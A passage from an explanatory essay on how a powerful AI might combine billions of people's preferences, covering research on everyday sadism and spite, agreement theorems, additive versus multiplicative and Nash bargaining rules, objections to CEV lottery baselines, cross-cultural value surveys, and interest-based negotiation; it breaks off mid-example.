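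The excluded could also object that they are losing their say because of what they would do with unchecked power, which they have never had. And if 90 per cent of people really were like this, the system would be following the wishes of the other 10 per cent, which might produce a much kinder world but not one that almost everyone had endorsed.

### How common hostile preferences are

Each of these proposals is easier to accept if there are few people like Max. Habryka thinks they are extremely rare, and puts the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 per cent. He has also been disappointed by the evidence that some people intrinsically like hurting others. In laboratory studies, psychologists and economists have found that milder forms of cruelty and spite are fairly common.

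Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs. About 27 per cent chose to kill live bugs in a grinding machine, though unknown to them it left the bugs unharmed. Another 27 per cent chose to help someone else kill them, 34 per cent chose to clean dirty toilets, and 13 per cent chose to put a hand in ice water. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing.

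In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. People with various unpleasant traits did this when it was easy, but only those who scored high on sadism would do a boring task first to earn the chance. This is better evidence of an appetite for cruelty than the bug experiment, where every option was unpleasant.

Later work supports the basic finding. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, reported eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, even towards people who hadn't provoked them. Their pleasure depended on believing the target had suffered, which suggests that a thrill alone wouldn't satisfy them but a convincing illusion of suffering might. They also tended to feel worse after being aggressive.

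Economists have studied spite by letting people destroy each other's money. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes this behaviour from punishing people who break social norms, because its motive is something more like envy or malice, and people will make others worse off even when they lose out too. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had participants win money by betting and gave some of them extra. Participants could then pay between 2 and 25 pence to destroy a pound of someone else's money, and a majority did. They destroyed more of the money held by the richest participants, and many seemed to care whether the owner deserved the money, so a sense of unfairness probably explains part of the result.

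Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove motives like these. Two players could destroy some of each other's earnings but gained nothing from it. Players destroyed money in fewer than one in ten decisions when the victim could tell who was responsible, and in about four in ten when chance also destroyed some of the money, so that the victim couldn't tell. Abbink and Herrmann (2011) found a smaller difference in a simpler version where destroying money cost a little. About 11 per cent of players destroyed money openly, and about 26 per cent did when they could hide it.

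None of these experiments tested whether anyone would reject a world without cruelty. Someone who pays a few pence to destroy a stranger's pound has a hostile preference, but it may be a passing, specific desire that they would happily give up for a good life. To learn whether it is a core value, researchers would have to ask whether that person would refuse an otherwise excellent life in which they could never hurt anyone.

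Small experiments could also miss the people who would refuse. If one person in a hundred were like Max, a random sample of 71 people would have about an even chance of including none of them.

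## How the rule for combining preferences changes the answer

Once we have decided whose preferences count, we still need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Reasonable rules can pick different worlds from the same preferences, and some give a small hostile group enormous influence. But no rule can pick a widely acceptable world if none exists, so it helps to know under what conditions one must exist.

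### When a widely acceptable option must exist

*Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) studies people who each accept a range of positions on a single scale, such as the temperature of a shared house. Each person's range has no gaps, so anyone who is comfortable at 18 degrees and at 22 is comfortable at everything in between.

If every two residents share an acceptable temperature, then one temperature suits them all. One resident's range starts highest, say at 20 degrees, and one resident's range ends lowest, say at 21. These two have a temperature in common, so the highest start can't be above the lowest end. Everyone else's range starts at 20 or below and ends at 21 or above, so everyone accepts 20. This is the simplest case of a theorem that Eduard Helly proved in 1913.

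Now suppose we know only that among any three residents, at least two share an acceptable temperature. Hana's range starts highest, at 23 degrees, and Leo's ends lowest, at 19. Their ranges don't overlap, so every other resident's range must overlap with at least one of theirs. A range that overlaps with Hana's must include 23, because no range starts above 23. Similarly, a range that overlaps with Leo's must include 19. Everyone therefore accepts 19 or 23, so the more popular of the two suits at least half the residents.

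In general, if every group of m people includes k who share an acceptable point, then some point is acceptable to at least (k − 1)/(m − 1) of the population. With k = 2 and m = 3, this is one half. Berg and colleagues apply the result to a street with fourteen restaurants where each resident eats only at the five nearest. Any three residents have fifteen choices among the fourteen restaurants, so at least two of them must share one. The result then implies that at least half of all residents eat at the same restaurant.

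One half falls well short of almost everyone, and the fraction can understate how much people agree. Suppose 99 per cent of people accept only 19 degrees and the rest accept only 23. In a group of four with two people from each camp, no three would agree. The best guarantee is then one half, the same as if the camps were equal in size.

When k is comfortably more than half of m, though, the guarantee becomes very strong. If every group of 100 people includes at least 60 who share an acceptable temperature, then all but 40 people in the whole population share one. The guarantee is this strong because the condition must hold for every group, even one deliberately filled with dissenters. A survey of randomly chosen groups could easily miss such groups, so it couldn't establish that the condition holds.

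### Why more issues make agreement harder

Worlds differ in many ways besides temperature. Suppose a town has to choose how much to spend on schools and hospitals. One resident insists on at least 6 million for schools, another insists on at least 6 million for hospitals, and a third won't accept a total above 11 million. Any two could agree on a budget, but all three can't, because the first two need at least 12 million between them.

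By Helly's full theorem, if there are d issues and every group of d + 1 people shares an acceptable option, then some option is acceptable to everyone. With two issues, every group of three must share an acceptable option. Berg and colleagues mention a dating website that claimed to match people on 29 dimensions, which would require every group of 30 to share one.

The weaker guarantees shrink too. For two or more issues, their formula is:

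guaranteed share = 1 − (1 − C(k, d+1) / C(m, d+1))^(1/(d+1))

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose nine people in every group of ten share an acceptable option.

| Number of issues | Share of the population sure to agree on one option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 9 or more | No guarantee |

The first row uses the simpler fraction, (k − 1)/(m − 1). The other figures are lower bounds, and the true minimums are probably higher.

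In the town, the difficulty is that the third resident's limit on one budget depends on the other. If everyone set a separate range for each issue, we could repeat the thermostat argument one issue at a time, and agreement between every two people would be enough for everyone to agree. With a weaker condition, the guarantee shrinks as issues are added, even when the ranges are separate. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) proves that if any three people include two who agree, and everyone sets separate ranges on d issues, some option suits at least 1/(2d) of the population. That guarantees a quarter of the population for two issues and 5 per cent for ten.

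All these results assume that people who accept two options also accept the compromises between them. That is reasonable when choosing a temperature, but not always when deciding who governs a holy city. Someone might accept either their own community or its rival governing the whole city, but not accept dividing it between them.

### Adding and multiplying

The theorems treat each option as either acceptable or not. Most rules for combining preferences also use how much people like each option. Suppose Nora and Joe have to choose between two outcomes. Nora scores the first at 10 and Joe scores it at 1, while both score the second at 5. Adding their scores favours the first outcome, by 11 to 10, but multiplying them favours the second, by 25 to 10.

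Joe's numbers represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by 10 or add 10 to each, but these changes can reverse the choice.

| | Nora 10, Joe 1 | Nora 5, Joe 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 |
| Product | 10 | 25 |
| Sum, with Joe's scores multiplied by ten | 20 | 55 |
| Product, with Joe's scores multiplied by ten | 100 | 250 |
| Sum, with 10 added to Joe's scores | 21 | 20 |
| Product, with 10 added to Joe's scores | 110 | 75 |

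Adding Nora's and Joe's scores requires a unit that they share, because changing the size of Joe's units reverses which option has the higher total. Moving his zero point doesn't affect that ranking, but it does reverse the ranking when the scores are multiplied. Multiplying therefore requires a zero point for each of them, though not a shared unit, since changing the size of Joe's units doesn't affect the ranking by product.

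One way to create a shared unit is to rescale each person's scores so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only these two outcomes, Nora and Joe each have a different favourite, so the outcomes tie. If we add a third outcome that nobody wants, which both originally scored at 0, the first outcome totals 1.2 and the second totals 1.5, so the second wins. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) notes that methods of this kind can conflict with standard principles of rational choice.

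Ruthenis would multiply people's utilities if their top-level values turned out to differ, partly because adding them is vulnerable to "utility monsters". A utility monster is someone who gets so much utility from resources that the sum is highest when they receive nearly everything. Multiplying is a reasonable response, but Ruthenis is wrong to say that it effectively maximises the expected utility of a randomly chosen person. That expected utility is the average, which always ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the number of people is fixed. If you had an equal chance of being Nora or Joe, your expected utility would be 5.5 in the first outcome and 5 in the second.

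Maximising the product also maximises the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their scores. This mean is about 3.2 for the first outcome and 5 for the second. Ruthenis also says that multiplying is meant to spread utility evenly. It does tend to favour even scores, but it still ranks scores of 12 and 4 above two scores of 6, because 48 is more than 36.

The product gives a lot of weight to people who are barely above zero, since raising someone from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising someone else from 50 to 100. If one person is at zero, the product is zero however well everyone else is doing. Negative scores give absurd results, because two people at −3 and −4 have a product of 12, while two people at 3 have a product of only 9. So the rule has to exclude any outcome that puts someone below their zero.

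Neither rule accounts for whether people find the result acceptable. If 6 is the lowest acceptable score, using the product leads to an outcome that neither Nora nor Joe finds acceptable, while using the sum leads to one that Nora does.

### Bargaining from a baseline

The mathematician John Nash gave the zero points a meaning. In his solution to the bargaining problem, each person's zero is what they would get if they failed to reach a deal, and the best deal has the highest product of gains:

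(Nora's score − her score without a deal) × (Joe's score − his score without a deal)

Suppose Nora and Joe are dividing ten units of something and each values every unit equally. If neither would get anything without a deal, the formula gives them 5 each. If Nora would get 4 without a deal and Joe would get nothing, the formula splits the remaining 6 evenly, so she ends up with 7 and he gets 3. Nora does better because she has less to lose from walking away. When two communities want the same holy site, the formula likewise favours the one that already controls it.

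*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's formula to one person who is torn between moral theories. It treats the theories as bargainers and gives more weight to those the person finds more plausible. In one example, each of two theories has a favourite option worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. With equal weights, adding and multiplying both lead to the compromise. If one theory has 80 per cent of the weight, adding selects that theory's favourite outright. Multiplying, with both baselines at 0, selects a lottery with a one in three chance of that favourite and a two in three chance of the compromise.

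The theories don't actually negotiate, so no fact about the world determines what would happen if they failed to reach an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possible baselines for this outcome: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that picks one theory at random and follows it, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better than bargaining for their purpose, though they don't think the case is clear-cut.

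Humanity's situation without a deal could serve as the baseline, but that would build in whatever advantages people hold now. The lottery is an attractive alternative because it gives everyone the same chance of ruling.

### How a hostile minority gains from the lottery

The lottery comes from a proposal for protecting minorities. Newberry and Ord develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that someone unsure about morality can imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A narrow majority therefore can't ignore everyone else, and both sides have a reason to compromise.

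Arbital suggests a similar parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for acting on what humanity would want after reflection. The idea is that delegates would spend their influence on whatever matters most to them. Vegans, for instance, wouldn't need to seize control of the system to protect animals, because in a world of abundance few people would care much about being able to hurt them.

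Thomas Cederborg, whose case of Bob and the heretic was a problem for separate utopias, found a serious flaw in this plan. Suppose the baseline is a lottery that picks one person at random to rule. Ninety-nine per cent of people would use their power to give everyone a life worth +1. The other 1 per cent would give everyone else a life worth −100. An ordinary person can then expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

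An empty world is worth 0, which is better for ordinary people than the baseline. Even a deal that gives them nothing is now an improvement, so the hostile 1 per cent can demand every resource in exchange for leaving people alone.

A smaller group can do the same if it would do more harm. One person in a million would be enough if that person's rule were about a million times as bad as an ordinary ruler's would be good. Unlike someone making a strategic threat, these people don't have to convince anyone they would follow through, because they want to hurt others.

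The outcome can also be much worse than an empty world. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want to punish them as severely as possible. They would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a milder one. Suppose the worst punishment is worth −1,000,000 to each heretic. If 1 per cent of people are fanatics, the lottery is worth about −9,999 to a heretic. A milder punishment worth −100 is then a gain of 9,899, and a good life worth 1 is a gain of 10,000. Under a rule based on gains, these two outcomes count as nearly the same for the heretic, but the fanatics care a great deal about the difference, so the rule can favour the punishment.

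In the version Cederborg examined, the delegates have to bargain as if chance decided the vote, although it doesn't. The heretics' delegates therefore agree to the milder punishment to avoid a danger that exists only under that assumption.

Yudkowsky conceded the point in a 2023 note on Arbital's article, calling it more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He also wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to carry out the proposal.

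### What happens without the lottery

If the majority decided instead, the 1 per cent would lose every vote, but Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else. Suppose 51 people out of 100 have a mild wish to hurt the other 49. Each member of the majority would gain 1 unit of utility, and each victim would lose 100. The total is 51 − 4,900 = −4,849, so adding utilities would rule this out. Majority rule would allow it, because the result depends only on how many people want something, regardless of how much it matters to them.

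The minority might be able to prevent the attack by compensating the majority. If the 49 gave each member of the majority something worth 2, each of the 49 would lose only a little over 2, and everyone would prefer the deal to the attack. But the majority could demand far more, and its victims would have to give something up just to keep the rest of what they already had.

Davidad, who defended the idea that goodness is a natural abstraction, proposed a different fix. The lottery winner could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world where nobody builds a superintelligent AI. The winner could not choose to torture heretics, because that would leave them worse off than in that world.

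A reader used an example with cakes to explain why this should leave plenty of options. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and twenty more are available. The fanatic gains a point for every new cake he gets and loses a point for every new cake that goes to a heretic. If he gets eleven more and each heretic gets one more, he is 2 points better off and each heretic is 1 point better off. Hostility doesn't rule out a Pareto improvement as long as there is enough to compensate the hostile person.

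Cederborg replied that some people can't be compensated. No matter how much cake Bob gets, he would rather have no powerful AI than one that spares a heretic like Steve, so he ranks every world with such an AI below the baseline. Steve also ranks every world where the AI punishes him below the baseline. Together, they block every Pareto improvement for eight billion people.

The reader accepted this argument and suggested a new baseline, in which the AI already exists but does nothing. Since this baseline would already contain an AI that spares heretics, Bob would have nothing further to lose. Cederborg answered that someone else with Bob's morality could think an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. This person would object only when the AI acted, so they would block every improvement on the new baseline.

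Removing hostile preferences wouldn't solve the problem either. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want to restore a temple. Builders had used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed. One man thinks anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and the other thinks they must rebuild the newer one. Neither wishes anyone harm, and most people would be happy with either temple. But if both men would rather have no powerful AI than one that makes the wrong choice, no option can satisfy them both.

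This is a decisive objection to giving everyone a veto, but it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to satisfy *almost* everyone, since they could overrule Bob and one of the Egyptians. They would still need a rule for deciding whom to overrule. Cederborg warns against loosening the requirement just until some option passes, because the result would then depend mostly on people who are very hard to satisfy but can only just be bribed. This is because the person with the least to gain from a deal gets the best terms, as Nora does with her extra units.

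### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg thinks these rules share a fault. When a system acts for billions of people, any one person, say Steve, has almost no influence over which preferences about Steve it adopts. Even if he has an equal vote on everything, other people decide whether it adopts a preference for hurting him.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* therefore proposes that a preference about Steve should count only if it expresses concern for his wellbeing or if he would approve of its counting. Everyone else would have the same protection. In the lottery, the hostile 1 per cent's wish to hurt people would no longer count. If that left them indifferent to everyone else, an ordinary person could expect at least 0.99 instead of −0.01, and would have no reason to accept an empty world. The rule would also stop the 51 people from hurting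 the other 49.

This is less drastic than the first stage of Kosoy's denosing, because kind preferences still count. Unlike Harsanyi's ban on malicious preferences, it can also exclude a preference held without malice. Cederborg considers this an advantage. He imagines someone who feels no hatred but thinks it would be rather nice if heretics were treated in a particular way that happens to be horrible. Harsanyi's ban might miss this preference, but the heretics could refuse to let it count.

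The exception for concern is more worrying because it could let Bob's wish to punish Steve count without Steve's approval. Inquisitors have often said that they punished heretics to save their souls. If Bob sincerely believes that punishment would save Steve's soul, his wish is a form of concern for Steve's wellbeing. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would prevent the original problem, but Bob and Steve disagree about what is good for Steve. The system could exclude Bob's wish by using Steve's own view of his wellbeing, but it would then have to overrule Bob's view.

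Steve's influence could also go too far. Vera may want the police to lock Max up so that he can't torture her. That is a preference about Max, and he wouldn't approve of it. We could reply that she really wants her own safety, which is a preference about herself, but Bob could use the same argument. He could say that he only wants to live under an ethical authority, which isn't a preference about Steve. To protect Vera without protecting Bob's demand, the designers would need a way to judge when a preference is really about someone else, which the rule doesn't provide.

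Roko objects that this kind of influence would cause more conflict than control over separate places would. The objection is strongest in cases like these, where two people each claim the right to decide. The two Egyptians, by contrast, have preferences about stones, so the rule gives neither of them any special say and leaves their dispute unresolved.

A reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* liked its focus on one flaw, but doubted that a real superintelligent system would have values as clean and easy to analyse as those in the thought experiment. Cederborg describes a large family of possible designs, and thinks that giving people this influence is necessary for their safety but far from sufficient.

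## Survey evidence on whether people share core values

If most people already care about the same things, a rule for combining preferences has fewer conflicts to resolve. Psychologists have asked people around the world what matters most in their lives, and the average answers are very similar from country to country. But in surveys about homosexuality, divorce and children's obedience, answers differ widely between countries, and on average the differences have grown since the 1980s.

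### A ranking that most countries share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire that lists more than fifty values, such as honesty, wealth and social order. People rated each one as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers averaged the ratings within ten broad types of value.

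| Type of value | Examples | Average rating in 13 nations |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Being helpful, honest and loyal to people close to you | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity, choosing your own goals | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment | 4.42 |
| Security | Family security, social order | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience, honouring parents | 4.19 |
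| Achievement | Success, ambition | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Daring, an exciting life | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Being devout, humble and respectful of tradition | 2.85 |
| Power | Wealth, authority, control over others | 2.35 |

These figures come from samples that roughly represented a nation or part of one. Schwartz and Bardi also had ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first, self-direction and universalism came close behind, and power ranked last.

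They used a correlation to measure how well the average order described each place. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and it was at least 0.80 in 83 per cent of the samples.

The main exceptions were the black African samples, which ranked conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people who grow up in large, crowded households need strict rules to get along. Answers in some of these samples were unreliable, but the African samples agreed closely with one another, so they probably reflect a real difference in how people rank values. The 13 national samples included no black Africans (the South African sample was of employed white people) and nobody from a mainly Muslim country, although the teacher and student samples covered several such countries.

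Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the common order by what groups need to survive. Families and societies depend on cooperation, so they teach children to be helpful and honest, and they discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms others. If they're right, this explanation provides a reason to expect people's broad preferences to be similar, which Ruthenis's counting argument lacked.

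But the averages hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. If half of a country's people rated tradition at 7 and the other half rated it at −1, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had rated it at 3. Yet tradition might be a core value for the first half and repugnant to the second.

Schwartz and Bardi's averages also leave out some of the hardest cases. They dropped eleven items, including "a spiritual life", "meaning in life" and "mature love", because their meaning differed between cultures and comparing the ratings would have been misleading. But many people would find a world without these things unacceptable.

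### Attitudes that have moved apart

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981. *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses an analysis of 40 of the survey's questions, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. The questions include whether divorce is justifiable and which qualities children should learn.

The analysis converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average for each question. It then used the standard deviation to measure the spread of those averages in each round of the survey. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 per cent for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children.

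Different countries joined the survey at different times, which could have created a false trend. But the result also held for 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. In these countries, the gap widened from the 1990s to the 2000s and then roughly levelled off.

Sometimes countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. In other cases, they moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average score for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

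Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries changing while Asia and Africa stayed much the same. Overcoming Bias calls this mildly good news, because the rest of the world isn't simply copying the West. The post also suggests that the gap may not last, since elites everywhere are probably closer to Western views and other people tend to follow elites eventually.

Attitudes toward homosexuality changed quickly in Canada, which could mean that disapproval was never a core value for many of the people who expressed it. But the survey sampled different people each time, so the change may have come from younger Canadians replacing older ones who kept their views.

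Countries agree more about some kinds of conduct than others. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) covers 25 countries. At least half of adults in every country said that married people having affairs was morally unacceptable, from 53 per cent in France to 92 per cent in Indonesia and Turkey, according to Catholic World Report's *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*. The range for homosexuality was far wider. White's *What Your Neighbors Really Think* quotes Pew's figures for the share who call it morally wrong: 5 per cent in Germany and Sweden, 39 per cent in the United States, 93 per cent in Indonesia and 96 per cent in Nigeria. Views can also change over time. The Pew report finds that fewer people now call divorce morally wrong in half of the countries Pew also surveyed in 2013.

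### Whether the findings conflict

Countries can rank values in the same order even as their ratings move further apart, and a correlation doesn't measure the size of those gaps. Suppose one country rates benevolence, security and tradition at 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them at 7, 4 and 1. The correlation between their ratings is 1, although they differ by two points on both benevolence and tradition.

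The surveys also asked different kinds of questions. Schwartz and Bardi asked about abstract principles, while many of the questions on which countries diverged most ask people to judge particular conduct. Answers to one kind may be a poor guide to answers to the other, as Indonesia and Sweden show. In the 1990s, the correlation with the worldwide pattern was 0.94 for Indonesian students and 0.91 for Swedish ones. (Among teachers, it was 0.76 and 0.84.) Those students and teachers aren't the same people as the adults in Pew's survey, but the correlations give no reason to expect 93 per cent disapproval of homosexuality in Indonesia and 5 per cent in Sweden.

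Ruthenis's argument about higher levels of description predicts this pattern of agreement about principles and disagreement about conduct. But we would see the same pattern if people used the same words for different things, as they might if everyone said they wanted a "good" world. The pattern also has exceptions. Countries have diverged on children's obedience, a fairly abstract value, while disapproval of affairs is widespread even though it concerns specific conduct.

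To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know what people have in mind when they rate a value. People who rate a value equally highly may still apply it differently. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research which found that Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most other European countries, people who cared more about equality in general also tended to care more about equality between men and women, but in Turkey they were slightly less likely to.

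### What people have in mind

Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value such as freedom or loyalty mattered, including who was there and what those people did. The researchers expected clear differences between the countries but found only a few. One was that 62 per cent of the Brazilians who wrote about protecting the environment mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians.

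The number of national differences was small partly because people within each country gave such varied answers. Only 14 examples were given by at least half of the people asked about a value in Brazil or Britain, and there were none in India. Two people from the same town could therefore easily disagree about what loyalty requires.

In a follow-up with 677 students, Brazilian and British participants saw short examples of behaviour and chose which of six values each one promoted. In both countries, participants clearly favoured the intended value for 86 of the 137 shared examples, including some that typically came to mind in only one of the countries. So a Brazilian and a Briton talking about protecting the environment may think of different things, but each would usually recognise what the other meant.

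There were exceptions. When the example was living your own life and not following the crowd, 83 per cent of the British participants chose freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline.

These results count against the idea that the shared words are empty. But most of the examples were uncontroversial, such as recycling or keeping a friend's secret, and people can recognise an example without approving of it.

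Agreement on political words may hide larger differences in values. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* reports the results of the Democracy Perception Index 2026, based on interviews with more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. More than two thirds said it was very important to have democracy in their country, and in most countries people named better living standards and wellbeing as its main purpose. Someone who wants democracy for that reason might accept an unelected government that made them richer, while someone who thinks people have a right to choose their rulers would not.

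### How people misjudge one another

People often overestimate how much others' values differ from their own. Hanel and colleagues mention a survey in which three quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from theirs. But a person's country explains only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how individuals rate values. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares people of different countries, religions, incomes and ages on 22 measures and reports an average overlap score of 93 out of 100.

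It is reassuring that average values differ so little between countries, but this is weak evidence that everyone can agree. If country explains so little of the variation in values, nearly all of it is between people who live in the same country and have to share its laws.

Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018), in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, asked a representative sample of 1,184 people in Greater Manchester to rate their own values and those of a typical local resident on a scale from 1 to 6. On average, they rated universalism, which includes concern for justice and nature, at 4.51 and power, which includes wealth and control, at 2.82. They thought a typical resident would rate them at 3.59 and 3.58. So they believed their neighbours cared about both about equally, when residents as a group reported caring far more about universalism.

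*On being better than average in values* (Elster, Bardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias among 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia. People who gave a value high priority usually thought it mattered more to them than to others, and those who gave it low priority usually thought it mattered less to them. Power was an exception, because even the people who valued it most didn't think they valued it more than others did. The pattern also appeared in a second American sample, whose members rated other people ten weeks after rating themselves.

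If nearly everyone claims to be kinder than average, they could be underestimating other people or flattering themselves. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well don't rate values as more important than others do, which favours the explanation that people underestimate others. Even so, a low rating for power isn't evidence that someone has no hostile preferences, since Max could want to watch Vera suffer without wanting wealth or authority.

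Recent results from Elster and colleagues partly match the worldwide order. Power ranked last in the United States, China and Malaysia. Benevolence ranked first in the United States, but security ranked first in China and Malaysia. The top of the ranking may therefore be less uniform than Schwartz and Bardi's averages suggest.

### What people want from a society

People who share guiding principles can still want different kinds of society. Some surveys ask more directly what kind of society people want, and a few find agreement we might not expect. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (2023) reports that most people sampled in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured one of four utopias: Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist or Religious. All four appeared across the countries, in different proportions.

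In a YouGov survey from August 2025, analysed in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), the typical respondent thought that raising someone's wellbeing from 2 to 3 was about twice as important as raising someone else's from 9 to 10. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues asked 300 people in the United Kingdom to weigh outcomes for themselves and others, and found that their preferences about fairness were unrelated to their politics. Left and right may therefore agree about helping the worst off more than their policy arguments suggest, although a study of 300 people in one country can't establish this more widely.

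People differ even in how much they value happiness, and some would not choose the happiest possible world. *Association Between Societal Conditions and the Idealization of Happiness* (2025) finds that how much happiness people aim for varies considerably between societies, partly because of religion.

Agreement in a survey can also weaken when people have to choose between priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 62.7 per cent of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When a separate group of Americans ranked eight issues, with 1 as the most important, extinction had an average rank of 5.32, well behind healthcare at 2.63 and poverty at 2.84. Almost any worthy aim can seem extremely important when people don't have to weigh it against others, so ratings like Schwartz and Bardi's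 may overstate what people would give up for a value.

None of these surveys asks which worlds people would refuse to live in. In *What could be?*, for example, participants imagined a future in which a problem they cared about, such as climate change or gun violence, had been solved. They rated how desirable and realistic their own imagined future was, but not anyone else's.

Asking people which utopias they would accept, as well as which they prefer, could change the answer completely. Suppose a quarter of people prefer each of the four utopias. If everyone would reject the other three, no utopia is acceptable to more than 25 per cent. If everyone could live happily enough in the Modern Green one, it is acceptable to all of them, though only a quarter prefer it. A survey of ideals would give the same results in both cases. Pew found that 39 per cent of Americans think homosexuality is wrong,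 but its figures don't measure how many of them would find a world that permits it unacceptable.

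## Experiments in finding agreement beneath opposed demands

Surveys record what people say they want. A mediator also asks why, because the reasons behind opposed demands sometimes don't conflict. In *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture on running businesses, Follett (1925) gives an example from the Harvard library. Another reader in a small room wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. The other reader only wanted more air, and Follett only wanted to stay out of the north wind, so neither had to give anything up.

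Follett called this integration. The usual alternatives are domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side gives up part of what it wants. She thought compromises tend not to last because people go on wanting the part they gave up. Haggling also hides what they want. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, representatives of women who earned $8 or $9 a week demanded a minimum of $22.40, so the employers still didn't know what the women thought they should be paid.

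The two readers in the library story didn't need to share an aim. One wanted air, the other wanted to avoid a draught, and the building allowed both. Although they look similar, the story differs in this way from Ruthenis's argument that people agree once we describe their wants more broadly. Follett's method can therefore work between people with quite different values. It fails when both sides want the same thing for the same reason, as when two communities want a site because it is holy to them.

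Roger Fisher and William Ury made the idea famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981), which tells negotiators to look past people's positions (what they demand) to their interests (why they demand it). According to Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett*, the book credits Follett only in its acknowledgements, for a story about "two men quarrelling in a library".

One of the book's main examples is the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. Egypt demanded the return of the whole Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied, and Israel refused. As TRANSCEND's *Camp David* explains, Egypt cared most about sovereignty, and Israel about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. They agreed that Israel would withdraw completely and Egypt would keep Sinai demilitarised.

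The Sinai agreement was less tidy than opening another window. The Cairo Review's *Half Right and Still Waiting* notes that Israel also had to leave settlements and airfields there. Fisher helped draft the agreement, according to LitCharts' guide to *Getting to Yes*, so he wasn't a detached judge of why it worked.

### Compatible interests that negotiators miss

In negotiation experiments, researchers usually give each participant a private list of how many points each outcome is worth. In an invented example, one participant plays a new recruit and the other plays an employer.

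| | Recruit | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Office: north / centre / south | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Start: now / in six weeks / in three months | 0 / 1 / 2 | 6 / 3 / 0 |
| Holiday: long / medium / short | 6 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| **Total for the middle option on everything** | 6 | 6 |
| **Total for north, now and long** | 10 | 10 |

Both parties want the northern office, and they could trade an early start for a long holiday. If they split the difference on every issue instead, each gets 4 fewer points, even though the split looks fair.

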